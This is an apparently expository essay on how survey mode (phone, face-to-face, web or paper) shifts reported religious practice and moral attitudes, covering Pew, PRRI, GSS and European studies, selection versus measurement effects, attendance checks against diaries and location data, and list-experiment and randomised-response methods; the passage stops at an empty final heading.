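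Hispanic respondents showed the reverse pattern when asked about their own group. By phone, 61% said Hispanics face a lot of discrimination, compared with 41% on the web. So members of a minority do not always play down discrimination against their own group in interviews.

The two largest gaps were in satisfaction with family life and social life, which have little to do with morality or religion. 62% of phone respondents were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44% on the web. For social life, the figures were 43% and 29%. General happiness did not differ, though it seems just as personal. It is hard to predict from a question's wording alone how much the mode will matter.

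The experiment has two limits. All the participants normally answered Pew's surveys on the web, and that experience may have made them less susceptible to an interviewer's influence than people who answer an unexpected call. The experiment also cannot establish which mode produces truthful answers. Pew points out that self-administered surveys have generally been more accurate where researchers could check the answers against records, but no such records exist for opinions.

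### Churchgoing in four comparisons

Attendance is the religious question with the most evidence. Besides the experiment and the bridge study, there are two other American comparisons of phone and self-administered answers.

*I Know What You Did Last Sunday* (Jones, Cox and Navarro-Rivera, 2014), a Public Religion Research Institute study, found that 30% of phone respondents said they seldom or never attend services, compared with 43% of online respondents. The share was also lower by phone among groups as different as Black Protestants (14%, compared with 24% online) and people without a religion (73%, compared with 91%). Among white evangelicals, according to Christianity Today, it was 9% by phone and 17% online, while the gap for Catholics and white mainline Protestants was 17 to 18 points.

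In 2019 and 2020, Pew Research Center compared its phone polls with a survey that people completed on the web or on paper. By phone, 43% said they attend religious services at least monthly, against 33% in the other survey. The shares who have no religion (28% in both) and who pray daily (49% and 48%) hardly differed. Pandemic church closures in 2020 are unlikely to explain the attendance gap, since people in Pew's online panel reported almost the same monthly attendance in the summers of 2019 (31%) and 2020 (32%).

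| Comparison | Answer | Phone | Web or paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew 2014, random assignment | Seldom or never | 36% | 43% | 7 points |
| PRRI 2014 | Seldom or never | 30% | 43% | 13 points |
| Pew 2019-20 | A few times a year or less | 55% | 66% | 11 points |
| Pew 2023-24 bridge study | Seldom or never | 40% | 49% | 9 points |

All four gaps run in the same direction, and the smallest comes from the only study with random assignment. The two 2014 studies found the same web figure, but their phone figures differ by six points. Weekly attendance shows the same pattern, at 31% on the web in both studies but 32% and 36% by phone. PRRI compared separate phone and online surveys, so its phone sample may have been more religious to begin with. Pew's practised panel members may also have been more candid with interviewers than PRRI's phone respondents. A true mode effect of around seven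 points, plus some effect from differences in who responds, would fit all four results.

Pew suggests that some people treat the question as one about identity when they talk to an interviewer, and give an answer closer to their behaviour when alone with a form. A Religion News Service commentator, who gives PRRI's weekly figures as 36% by phone and 31% online, doubted that the study shows what people really did last Sunday. That doubt is fair for any comparison of two self-reports, because only an outside check, such as a head count or a diary, can show how close either is to actual behaviour.

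### Face-to-face interviews and the General Social Survey

NORC at the University of Chicago has traditionally conducted the General Social Survey (GSS) by interviewing Americans at home. In 2022, it tested a combination of interviews and web forms. NORC offered one randomly selected part of the sample an in-person interview first, then invited people who had not responded to answer on the web. The rest of the sample received the offers in the opposite order.

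NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* examines 163 variables from that survey. NORC modelled how likely people were to choose each answer option in each mode, adjusting for age, sex, race, education, marital status and a few other traits. It labelled a variable "likely mode sensitive" if at least one option differed between modes by more than chance would readily explain, after correcting for the number of comparisons. It used the label "requires further investigation" for variables that missed that threshold but still concerned the researchers.

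NORC gave only 23 variables the first label, including attendance at religious services and whether extramarital sex is wrong. Three abortion questions received the second label, as did frequency of prayer and being born again. NORC classed belief in God, homosexuality, same-sex marriage, premarital sex, teenage sex and four other abortion questions as less likely to be mode sensitive. Self-rated religiousness appears under both the second and third labels, probably by mistake.

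The GSS results on attendance agree with the phone studies. The GSS seems to show a larger gap between modes on prayer than Pew found, because NORC says web respondents reported much lower religious activity and belief on a set of measures that includes prayer. Face-to-face interviewers may put more pressure on respondents than phone interviewers do, or the people who answered on the web may have been less religious.

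NORC warns that these differences are not true mode effects. It randomized the order in which it offered people the survey modes, but they could choose which offer to accept, and the timing and size of the payment also varied. Adjusting for age or education doesn't remove differences in religiosity between people of the same age and education. Similar doubts apply to the jump in the GSS's "no religion" share between 2018 and 2021, when the GSS moved from interviews to a mainly web-based survey.

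The result for homosexuality also needs care because NORC left out "don't know" answers, refusals and skipped questions, which it separately noted were often less common on the web. In Pew's bridge study, most of the drop in disapproving answers seemed to come from people giving no answer instead. After rescaling, the two Pew surveys still differ by about five points on acceptance, but a strict correction for many comparisons could easily leave a gap of that size statistically insignificant. NORC's label makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out one the size of Pew's.

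Americans' views on sexual morality vary by topic. Many accept same-sex marriage but condemn adultery, so someone with a relaxed view of affairs might well prefer not to tell an interviewer. This is a guess, because NORC doesn't give the size or direction of the gap between survey modes for the question on extramarital sex.

### Evidence from outside the United States

The European Values Study (EVS) could provide better evidence. It asks about religion, family and morality, and shares many questions with the World Values Survey. It has traditionally used face-to-face interviews lasting about an hour, but in its 2017 round, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Iceland, the Netherlands and Switzerland ran self-administered versions alongside the interviews (Luijkx, Jónsdóttir and colleagues, 2021, *The European Values Study 2017*).

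Denmark's design is the easiest to interpret. Statistics Denmark drew people from the population register and randomly assigned them to an interview or to a self-administered web or paper questionnaire with the full set of questions. The response rate was 51% for the interviews (1,696 respondents) and 42% for the questionnaire (1,666 respondents). With samples of that size, researchers can detect a gap of about 3.4 points on an evenly split question, before allowing for weighting or the influence of individual interviewers. People with higher education were over-represented to almost the same extent in both groups, so education would explain little of any gap.

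In the other countries, the self-administered surveys and the interviews differed in further ways. In Germany, the full-length self-administered survey took place in the autumn of 2018, several months after the interviews ended. The Dutch web survey used an existing online panel and had a response rate of 82%, compared with 48% for the interviews. Germany, Iceland, the Netherlands and Switzerland also used shorter questionnaires, in which each person answered a common core and two of four thematic blocks. This kept the web survey to a manageable length, but people could reach the same moral question after answering different earlier ones.

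Luijkx and colleagues report on response rates, sample composition and data quality, not on how far moral or religious answers shifted between modes. But they found that respondents left more questions unanswered on paper than on the web in every country that offered both. The two self-administered modes can therefore differ from each other, which matters for mode comparisons because more than a third of the respondents in Pew's main survey answered on paper.

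Other European evidence comes from surveys and censuses that changed mode without an experiment. When Spain's Center for Sociological Research switched its monthly surveys from in-person to phone interviews in April 2020, the share of people who called themselves atheist, agnostic or indifferent to religion immediately rose by five percentage points (Hackett and Conrad, 2026, *Changing survey measures and measuring change*). Both modes used an interviewer, so people may find irreligion easier to admit by phone than in person. The rise could also reflect the start of the pandemic, which coincided with the switch, or phone calls reaching different people.

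Hungary's census shows a similar jump over a longer period. The share without a religion rose by nine percentage points between 2001, when enumerators interviewed people in person, and 2011, when people could also answer online or by mail. It rose by only two more points by 2021, when people had the same options. Hackett and Conrad think the change of mode may have contributed significantly to the first rise. But secularisation continued over the same decade, and the census has no parallel sample to separate the two effects.

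Some of the same countries also changed their questions, which can affect results at least as much as changing the survey mode. Slovakia's census recorded 15% without a religion in 2011, when it used a single question, and 25% in 2021, when it asked whether people had a religion before asking which one. The European Social Survey had already found 25% in 2012 using the two-step format, so much of the apparent rise may come from the new question. When Australia moved "no religion" from last to first in its list of answers, the share rose from 24% to 33% in five years, while surveys that kept the same question recorded a rise of about three points. *How Measurement Changes Can Exaggerate the Growth of Religious “Nones”* (Conrad and Hackett, 2026) concludes that the non-religious population is growing, but that changes in measurement have sometimes exaggerated the growth. A difference in survey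 mode between two baselines therefore matters most for religious identity when the question wording also differs.

There is little evidence on this from Africa, Asia or the Middle East. The studies of interviewers in Egypt, Morocco and 36 African countries compared answers given to different interviewers, and no one in them answered without an interviewer. The Ugandan experiment with small business owners compared phone with in-person interviews but had no self-administered group. None of these studies measures how Nigerians' or Indonesians' answers about religion would differ on a private form.

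The American figures are a poor substitute for data from countries where nearly everyone is religious. People there may have little to exaggerate, or the few who are not religious may have much more reason to hide it. Even the direction of the effect can differ from the American pattern, as it did when Egypt's Christians described themselves as less observant to veiled interviewers.

### Effects by type of question

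The table groups the results by question type. Unless otherwise noted, each gap is the phone share minus the web or paper share, in percentage points.

| Type of question | Size and direction | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Religious behaviour | "Seldom or never" attends: 7 to 13 lower. Weekly attendance: 1 to 5 higher. Daily prayer: 1 to 3 higher. | High for attendance: four US comparisons agree, and the GSS flags it. Prayer barely moves by phone, but the GSS raises doubts about face-to-face interviews. |
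| Religious belief | Belief in God, heaven or hell: within 2 points. Disbelief: 4 to 5 lower. Religion "very important": no significant gap to 6 higher. | Fairly high for people who affirm a belief, and the GSS also finds belief in God relatively stable. The gap on importance varies with the study and the preceding questions. |
| Religious identity | No religion: 0 to 1 lower in Pew's phone and web-or-paper comparisons. In Spain, 5 higher by phone than in person. | High in the US once the self-administered sample includes people who prefer paper. Uncertain elsewhere, where wording often changed too. |
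| Sexual morality | Acceptance of homosexuality and same-sex marriage: about 0. Disapproval: 5 to 7 lower, with more missing answers. | Moderate: the sizes come from a single bridge study. The GSS flags extramarital sex but not homosexuality or same-sex marriage. |
| Attitudes to groups | Immigration a "change for the worse": 15 lower. "A lot" of discrimination against gay people, Hispanics or Black people: 10 to 14 higher. Questions about women: little or no gap. | Large effects in both Pew studies, but they depend on the group in question and on who is answering. Black respondents reported less discrimination against Black people by phone. |

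## Telling changed answers from changed samples

Most of the gaps above come from surveys in which different people answered in each mode, so the gaps could reflect who responded as well as how they answered. To separate the two, researchers have to estimate what the people who filled in the form would have told an interviewer.

### Splitting a gap in two

Call the people who answered on the web W and the people who answered face to face F. Let S(W, web) be the share of group W that gives a certain answer on the web, and S(W, face) the share of the same group that would give it to an interviewer. The gap between the two results is then

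S(W, web) − S(F, face) = [S(W, web) − S(W, face)] + [S(W, face) − S(F, face)]

The first bracket is the measurement effect among web respondents. The second is the selection effect, which is the difference we would see between the two groups if interviewers had questioned both. S(W, face) appears with a minus sign and then a plus sign, so it cancels out, and we can't work out its value from the gap alone.

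The table uses invented numbers for the share of people who say they seldom or never attend religious services. A real survey would produce only the two figures marked "observed".

| Group | On the web | To an interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Web respondents | 48% (observed) | 41% |
| Face-to-face respondents | 40% | 36% (observed) |

Of the 12-point gap, seven points are the measurement effect (48 − 41) and five are the selection effect (41 − 36). We could also start from the people who spoke to an interviewer. Their answers would change by only four points on a web form (40 − 36), which leaves eight points for selection (48 − 40). Both calculations are correct. They differ because the interviewer influences one group more than the other. Converting an interview-based baseline into a web-based one requires the four-point figure, since the baseline describes the people who were interviewed face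 to face.

The two effects can also cancel out. If 36% of both the web group and the interviewed group chose the answer, but only 29% of the web group would have given it to an interviewer, the surveys would agree exactly despite a measurement effect of seven points.

Weighting removes only part of the selection effect. Suppose the web group is younger, and age accounts for three of the five selection points. Weighting by age cuts the gap from 12 points to nine, and a researcher who calls all nine a mode effect overstates it by two. Toulemon, Charrance and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Paper on Multi-Mode GGS Data*, distinguish nonresponse that depends on known traits, which weights can correct, from nonresponse that depends on something unrecorded. For example, people who are temporarily upset may be willing to fill in a web form but not to receive a visitor. Weights for age and education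 won't bring such people into a face-to-face sample, and they might also fail to bring religious people who distrust online surveys into a web sample.

### The sudden fall in American religiosity

The GSS ran into this problem in 2021. It had mostly interviewed people at home, but during the pandemic it mailed out invitations to a web questionnaire and used the phone as a supplement. *A Nonresponse Bias Analysis of the 2021 General Social Survey* (Tanenbaum, Geistwhite and Wells, 2023) reports that the response rate fell from 59.5% in 2018 to 17.4%. Several measures of strong religious commitment fell too. Religion News Service reported that fewer people than in 2016 said they took the Bible literally, prayed frequently or had a strong religious affiliation. The sociologist Michael Hout said that these measures had held steady or slipped only slightly before dropping sharply.

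A collapse like that fit neither side of an older dispute. In 2017 the sociologists Landon Schnabel and Sean Bock had argued that only moderate religion was declining in the United States. Voas and Chaves replied that the intensely religious were also becoming fewer, but so slowly that Schnabel and Bock's method had missed it. Schnabel and Bock defended their original position in *The Continuing Persistence of Intense Religion in the United States*.

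Schnabel, Bock and Hout argued in the journal *Sociology of Religion* in 2024 that the most religious people had dropped out of the survey. They used a panel of participants from the 2016 and 2018 GSS who were asked to answer again in 2020, so they knew how religious both those who responded and those who didn't had been. By RNS's account, 36% of the 2016 participants took the Bible literally, compared with 25% of those who completed the follow-up. RNS attributes the difference to who came back, which implies that both figures describe answers from 2016. If so, both groups had given those answers to interviewers, and the 11-point gap is a selection effect with no measurement effect.

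That is a lot of selection. If half of the 2016 participants completed the follow-up, for example, then 47% of the other half must have been literalists. This would mean that about 35% of literalists came back, compared with 59% of everyone else.

The people who dropped out were also more distrustful of institutions and less connected to civic life and the internet, so standard demographic weights would probably not correct for their absence. Religion Watch's *Current Research* describes a 2022 conference version of the argument, in which Schnabel found that intense religiosity had not declined, and had even risen slightly, once he accounted for the dropouts. He also noted that the web form let people call their religiosity "somewhat strong", an option earlier surveys had not offered, and some who would once have said "strong" may have chosen it.

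The panel evidence has two limits. Panels lose people between waves in any mode, so some of the 11 points might have appeared even if interviewers had gone back to every address. The 2021 survey also drew a fresh sample, and people in it may have had different reasons for not taking part than panel members who had already sat through one long interview.

### Replies and other tests

The political scientist Ryan Burge told RNS that web surveys give a more accurate picture, because people exaggerate their religiosity to make a good impression on an interviewer. He thought the earlier GSS had undercounted people without a religion, and that the 2021 figure of about 30% was more in line with other surveys. But many of those surveys also run online, so they could share the same selection effect. Burge was also talking about how people answer, while Hout was talking about who responds. Web surveys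 may miss some of the most religious people and still get franker answers from the rest.

NORC checked its own GSS data for nonresponse bias. Tanenbaum and colleagues compared 2,216 people who completed the 2021 survey on the day the invitation arrived with 200 who took at least 30 days. They used the late respondents as stand-ins for people who never answered, reasoning that the late respondents would not have answered either if NORC had made less effort. They found "insufficient evidence" of bias on religious beliefs and habits.

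This is weak evidence against Schnabel, Bock and Hout. With only 200 late respondents, chance could hide a difference of about seven points on an evenly split question, even before allowing for weighting. More importantly, people who responded after a month still filled in a web form, so they won't resemble the most religious people if those people avoid such forms altogether. Tanenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that they have no information on the 82.6% who did not respond.

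A more direct test is to interview the nonrespondents. Brenner (2018), in *Does Survey Nonresponse Bias Estimates of Religious Service Attendance?*, sampled 3,000 addresses in and around Boston. He invited half to answer an automated phone survey, and interviewers contacted the other half by phone, or in person if the address had no listed number. He then sent interviewers to a random selection of people who had not responded to the phone surveys, and more than 40% took part. Their reported attendance differed little from that of the initial respondents, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

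Brenner also describes an earlier Pew experiment in which extra effort raised the response rate of a phone survey from 25% to 50%. Weekly attendance was 37% in the standard survey and 36% in the one with extra effort.

These results suggest that a low response rate doesn't by itself distort figures on churchgoing. They don't settle the GSS dispute, because neither study used a web form. Brenner also had only 143 phone respondents and 128 follow-up interviews with people who had not answered the phone survey, so he could have missed a difference of up to about 12 points. In the automated half of the study, the initial respondents answered a recording, while the follow-up group answered an interviewer. If the follow-up group was less religious but gave more pious answers to an interviewer, the two effects could have offset each other.

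Later GSS surveys offered both modes. *Recent Changes in GSS Questions on Religion* (Schapiro, 2026) gives the share of respondents without a religion in each mode. The figures are unweighted because the GSS weights do not support analysis of a single mode. The bottom row includes people who answered by phone.

| No religion | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 22.9% | n/a | 24.3% | 20.7% |
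| Web | n/a | 29.7% | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| All respondents | 23.3% | 28.4% | 28.1% | 26.8% |

In the 2024 GSS, the shares of people reporting no religion in the two modes were almost 12 points apart. Pew found a gap of at most one point on this question between phone and self-administered surveys, so most of the GSS difference probably comes from who ended up in each mode. Pew's result may not carry over to the GSS, though, because people may find it harder to admit having no religion in person than by phone.

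The wording changed as well. Until 2018, interviewers asked, "Is it Protestant, Catholic, Jewish, some other religion, or no religion?" From 2021, the question no longer named any examples. Web respondents could see a list of options, but interviewers had no card to show, so people who answered in person had no prompt. Schapiro concludes that it is difficult to separate the effect of the new wording from real change during the pandemic. In *What's New in 2024*, NORC asks researchers to state that changes since 2021 may reflect real change, new methods or both.

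The evidence for selection is fairly strong for biblical literalism, because the panel allows people to be compared on answers they gave before the mode changed. The claim that intense religion did not decline at all is less secure, because it depends on how well an adjustment can account for the people who left.

### Continuity is not accuracy

If the weights supplied with the GSS don't suit a single mode, researchers can build new ones. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey*, a 2026 preprint, does this for the 2022 and 2024 surveys. It weights the interviewed respondents (face to face and phone together) to match the full GSS sample on demographic traits, then does the same for the web respondents. The two groups then have the same demographic make-up, so demographics can't explain a gap between them.

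The preprint compares both halves with the GSS of 2016 to 2018 on 143 attitude items in eight subject areas. The interview-based estimates were closer than the web estimates to the older figures on 70% of the items. This pattern remained after demographic adjustment, so demographic differences can't fully explain it. The rest could be a measurement effect, or a difference between people of the same age, sex and education, such as the distrust that Schnabel, Bock and Hout found among dropouts.

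The 70% doesn't measure accuracy, because the surveys of 2016 to 2018 were also interviews, and an interview-based estimate from 2022 probably contains the same distortion. Suppose that in both 2018 and 2022, 45% of people never go to church but only 36% tell an interviewer so, and that the 2022 web survey finds 44%. The 2022 interviews then match the old series exactly but are nine points too low, while the web figure is eight points away from the old series and only one point too low. Someone studying trends may well prefer the interviews, because a constant error cancels out when one year is subtracted from another, but this evidence gives no reason to prefer them for finding out what people believe.

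A survey in a new mode can come closest to an old figure even when opinion has changed, because the mode gap happens to offset the change. This happened with Pew's question on discouraging homosexuality, and it could also explain some of the 30% of items on which the GSS web estimates came closer.

### What each design has to assume

Random assignment is the most convincing way to isolate a measurement effect. In a panel experiment like Pew's 2014 study, the two groups should be alike, so S(W, face) and S(F, face) are equal apart from random error and the selection effect disappears. This assumes that nearly everyone completes the survey in their assigned mode. *A Difference-in-Differences Approach for Estimating Survey Mode Effects* (2023) warns that experiments lose their advantage if people accept one mode more readily than the other. For example, if reluctant churchgoers hang up on the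 interviewer but fill in the form, the selection effect returns. A panel experiment also measures the effect most directly for panel members, who may react to interviewers differently from other people.

Pew also ran a mode experiment in its survey of Jewish Americans. Pew Research Center's *Statistically isolating the effect from survey mode* (2021) reports no meaningful mode effect on which branch of Judaism people identified with. Phone respondents did report more socially desirable behaviour than people who filled in the form themselves, and on some questions they favoured the options they heard last. Among Americans generally, too, reported religious practice varies by mode while religious identity hardly does. Seeing this pattern in a religious minority is useful because being "a good member of the community" may mean something other than weekly attendance there. As with any mode experiment,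 these findings are valid only if the people who completed each version were comparable, or if statistical adjustment made them so.

The 2022 GSS experiment randomized only the order in which people were offered web and face-to-face interviews. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

| | Interview first | Web first |
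|---|---|---|
| Households in sample | 3,844 | 11,168 |
| Completed surveys | 1,540 | 2,004 |
| Answered face to face | 62% | 31% |
| Answered on the web | 28% | 60% |
| Weighted response rate | 49.9% | 50.8% |

Wells and colleagues compared 614 answer options from 177 attitude questions between the two halves of the sample. Among people who answered in the first mode they were offered, 30% of the options differed significantly between the halves. After NORC added the people it had followed up in the other mode, fewer than 4% differed, which is no more than chance would produce.

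The experiment can't show that mode barely matters. The 30% mixes measurement and selection, because the people who answered the first web invitation included more white, married and college-educated respondents than those who accepted the first interview. The final comparison is also between two mixtures of modes. In the web-first half, NORC followed up only about a fifth of nonrespondents in person, so each of those 619 interviews should count roughly five times in the weighted results. Together they count as about 3,095 interviews, compared with 1,208 web answers, so the web share is 28% if we leave out phone and mixed cases. The same calculation for the interview-first half gives 31%. The real weights are more complicated, but if the two halves contain about the same share of web answers, their results would agree even if the modes differed greatly.

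The experiment shows that NORC can start with either mode and arrive at much the same survey, provided it follows up in the other. NORC repeated the design in 2024 and says the conclusions did not change.

When researchers can't assign modes, they can try to measure selection with outside records. *Environmental Attitudes, Concerns, and Behaviors Across Survey Modes* (Lindholm, Steinmetz and Sapin, 2024) does this for Switzerland and Finland, where population registers reliably record age and other traits. It estimates how these traits affected the chance of answering on the web or on paper, then compares the answers while holding that chance constant. Age, education and employment status accounted for the selection effects, and no significant measurement effect on environmental attitudes or behaviour remained.

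This approach assumes that the recorded traits capture everything that influences both the choice of mode and the answer. That may be close to true for environmental attitudes, but it is doubtful for religion unless the register records something about religion. Finland's does, and Religion Watch describes a study that used register data from 1971 to 2020 to follow membership of the Lutheran church. Such data could show whether church members are more likely to refuse a web survey, though not how devout they are. Lindholm and colleagues also compared two self-administered modes, so their result doesn't show how an interviewer affects answers. Only 289 people in the Finnish sample answered on paper, so a small difference would be hard to detect.

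Another option is to draw a separate representative sample for each mode, as the Generations and Gender Survey did in Uruguay and in a French test. Toulemon and colleagues found that web respondents left more questions blank than people who spoke to an interviewer, and more often gave the same answer to a whole series of questions. Web respondents also gave uncommon answers more often. The researchers attribute the uncommon answers to weaker social desirability, reasoning that people see the most common answer as the normal one. That is plausible, but careless clicking would also produce uncommon answers. The design depends on both samples remaining representative after refusals, or on weights being able to correct them.

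Panels allow one more comparison when some members switch modes between waves. Suppose the share who seldom attend religious services rises from 36% to 44% among people who move from an interview to the web, and from 38% to 40% among people interviewed both times. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the second change from the first, which gives a mode effect of six points. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is only valid if they would have changed by the same amount without the switch. If the people who move to the web are young adults who are also leaving the church faster, the estimate is too high.

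Simpler statistical adjustments can make estimates of mode effects worse. The difference-in-differences paper points out that researchers who compare modes often control for traits that depend on the mode. Party affiliation is an example, since Pew and NORC both found that answers about it may shift between modes. Controlling for it can remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Controlling for survey mode when studying something else, such as the link between education and prayer, can bias the result. If education and religiosity both affect who answers on the web, then comparing people within each mode means comparing groups already selected on both traits. *When, and how much, might effect estimates be biased* (Tomova, Silverwood and Wright, 2026) reports simulations in which controlling for mode under strong selection introduced substantial bias and sometimes reversed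 the sign of the relationship. Without selection, only unusually large mode effects caused much bias. The paper also applied the same adjustment to a British study of people born in 1958, and the results hardly changed, so the risk may be small in many real surveys. It is greatest when the sample splits evenly between modes, as the 2022 GSS nearly does, with 1,636 web and 1,573 face-to-face respondents.

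## Estimating what people hold back

These designs can show how far an interviewer changes people's answers, but not which answer is true. The answers about churchgoing could be far from the truth both on the form and over the phone. To find out, researchers need evidence other than self-reports, and such evidence exists for some kinds of behaviour.

### Checking claims about churchgoing

In 1993, Hadaway, Marler and Chaves compared what Americans told pollsters with churches' own attendance figures, and also counted cars in car parks. About half of the Christians who called themselves weekly attenders probably were not, according to Religion News Service's *How many Mormons are actually in church every week in the US* (2024). But a head count gives only a total, so it can't show who exaggerated, and any congregation the researchers miss makes the exaggeration look larger.

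In a time diary, people list everything they did the day before, so nobody has to admit to skipping church. Presser and Stinson (1998) found that diaries and self-administered questions each cut reported weekly attendance by about a third, compared with an interviewer's direct question. Because the two methods reduce the pressure to overreport in different ways, their agreement is good evidence that self-administered questions give more accurate answers. Brenner later compared diaries and surveys across countries and found a lot of exaggeration in the United States and Canada but much less in Europe, so it would be a mistake to apply an American correction to European data.

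More recently, Pope (2024), in *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, used location data from about 2.1 million smartphones to count visits to places of worship on each religion's main day of worship from April 2019 to February 2020. He found that 21% of people went in at least 11 of the 47 weeks, which he treats as monthly attendance. In Pew's 2019 and 2020 surveys, 43% of people interviewed by phone said they attended at least monthly, compared with 33% of those who answered on the web or on paper. On these figures, replacing the interviewer with a form closes 10 points of the 22-point gap between phone interviews and location data.

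Pope found that 5% of people attended weekly, compared with 22% in surveys. This larger gap is less certain because a weekly attender had to appear in the phone data in at least 36 of the 47 weeks. Someone who went in 40 weeks but left their phone at home for six of them would not count. When Pope included visits on any day of the week, the figure rose to 9%, which he considers too high because it includes parents taking children to preschool.

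Lyman Stone objected that phones left at home and poor reception inside churches could badly bias the results. In *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance* (2024), Pope accepts that both happen but thinks the bias is smaller than Stone does. In his survey of about 5,000 people, 87% of those who attend regularly said they always or almost always take their phones. When he tested the location data on other crowds, it matched average attendance at baseball games almost exactly but missed about 30% of the crowd at basketball games.

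The American Time Use Survey, a government diary study, suggests less overreporting. It found that 19% of Americans attended worship on a typical Sunday in 2019. In surveys from around that time, 22% said they attended weekly and another 8% said at least monthly. If the first group went three Sundays in four and the second group one in three, about 19% would be in church on any given Sunday (22 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.33). Many people who say "weekly" may therefore attend regularly but round up.

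The checks disagree about the size of the exaggeration, but they all suggest that interviews inflate regular attendance and that forms inflate it less.

### Attitudes leave no record

Records have exposed misreporting on other subjects too. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63% (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020, *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*). People report less than half of the business tax evasion, social security fraud and cheating that outside sources reveal, according to *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025).

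Researchers have no record against which to check people's stated views on abortion or premarital sex. When they compare two ways of asking, they therefore often assume that "more is better", meaning that the method that gets more people to admit something embarrassing is more accurate. *Can a List Experiment Improve Validity of Abortion Measurement?* describes this assumption as widely accepted when several kinds of evidence already suggest that people under-report a stigmatised behaviour. Such evidence is usually missing for moral attitudes.

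It may be unclear which answer is embarrassing, because interviewers shifted Black and white respondents' answers about discrimination in opposite directions in Pew's 2014 experiment. People filling out a form alone may also choose a harsh answer as a joke or because the question annoyed them.

Some people may have no hidden opinion. Blair and colleagues define bias as the difference between a person's answer and a single true value, and they note that the definition fails if no such value exists. Someone who has never thought much about premarital sex could sound tolerant to an interviewer and stricter on a form without hiding anything. Even when a private opinion exists, whether a model should match it is a separate question.

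Indirect questioning tries to remove the reason for hiding. These methods estimate how common a view is without any respondent revealing their own answer.

### The list experiment

In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group gets a list of innocuous statements, and the other gets the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone says how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones. The estimated share for whom the sensitive statement is true is

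mean count with the sensitive statement − mean count without it

Blair and colleagues illustrate this with a survey taken after Kenya's 2007 election and analysed by Eric Kramon. All respondents heard four statements about the campaign, including one about having met a politician. The first group heard only these. The second also heard "You received money from a party or politician", and the third also heard a statement about voting for a party or politician because of such money. The table shows the share of each group that gave each answer.

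| Number of true statements | Four statements only | Plus receiving money | Plus voting because of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 37.8% | 42.9% | 35.9% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 14.7% | 19.9% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 5 | n/a | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Respondents | 622 | 653 | 569 |
| Mean | 1.73 | 1.93 | 1.96 |

Subtracting the means gives estimates of 20% for receiving money (1.93 − 1.73) and 23% for voting because of it (1.96 − 1.73). The true share can't be larger for the second, because only people who took money could have voted for that reason. But each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the figures don't contradict each other. When interviewers asked directly, the share who admitted receiving money was about the same as the list estimate, but the share who admitted that it had influenced their vote was clearly lower.

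The method is this imprecise because the innocuous statements add noise and only part of the sample sees the sensitive one. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 people and the counts have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the estimate is

√(1²/1,000 + 1²/1,000) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points, which means a margin of error of almost nine points. Asking the same 2,000 people directly would give a standard error of about 1.1 points if opinion were evenly split. For something rare, the noise can swamp the estimate. *Exposure to wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina* estimated by this method that 2.4% of people had been victims themselves, with a 95% interval from −5.4% to 10.2%.

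Using typical values from past experiments, Blair and colleagues put the standard error at 4.1 points for 2,000 respondents. To match the precision of a direct question, a researcher would need 28,000. The direct question may be biased, though, so the comparison has to include both kinds of error:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

With 2,000 respondents, a direct question that is off by 3.9 points has a total error of about 4.1 points, the same as an unbiased list experiment. With 1,000, the two methods have equal error when the direct question is off by 5.6 points, a figure that a later correction note, *Errata*, raised slightly. The bias has to be much larger, above 16 points, for a list experiment with 1,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so an experiment of that size would probably miss the seven-point mode effect that Pew found for churchgoing.

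Researchers can halve the variance with a double list, in which each respondent gets the short version of one list and the long version of another. *Can you repeat the question?* describes an interview survey that used this design. Respondents still had to search their memories and keep a running count while they listened.

### Randomised response and the crosswise model

Stanley Warner proposed another method in 1965. The respondent uses a random device, such as a spinner, that the interviewer can't see. With probability p it picks the statement "I never go to church", and otherwise it picks the opposite, "I sometimes go to church". The respondent says only "true" or "false". If π is the share who never go, the share λ who answer "true" is

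λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives Warner's estimate:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p = 0.7 and 42% answer "true", then π = (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (1.4 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.30. The researcher learns that about 30% never go, without knowing which respondents they are. The estimate is again less precise: with 2,000 respondents, the standard error is 2.8 points, compared with 1.0 for a direct question. A p closer to 1 would reduce the noise but protect respondents less, and at p = 0.5 the answers would carry no information.

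The method works only if people follow the instructions. If one person in ten distrusts the spinner and always says "false", the share of "true" answers falls from 42% to 37.8%, and the estimate drops from 30% to about 20%.

The crosswise model replaces the spinner with an innocuous statement whose frequency is known, such as "My mother's birthday is in January, February or March", which is true of about a quarter of people. Respondents read it alongside the sensitive statement and answer either "both or neither are true" or "exactly one is true". Neither answer looks incriminating, so people should be less inclined to protect themselves by answering falsely. Warner's formula still works, with p as the frequency of the innocuous statement and λ as the share who answer "both or neither".

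Careless respondents cause a different problem here. If the sensitive statement is true of nobody, 75% should answer "both or neither". If a tenth of the sample clicks at random, that share falls to 72.5% (0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 50), and the formula gives (0.725 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.5 − 1) = 0.05, an estimate of 5% when the true figure is zero. Anyone who assumes that higher estimates are more accurate would mistake this error for an improvement.

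Höglinger and Jann tested the crosswise model and other randomised survey methods in 2018 by comparing what people reported about cheating in online dice games with how they had actually played. The crosswise model produced a substantial number of false positives, and none of the randomised methods beat a direct question. False positives are a serious problem for estimates of unpopular moral views, because when few people hold a view, even a small number of careless answers can account for much of the estimate.

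### Atheism and homosexuality

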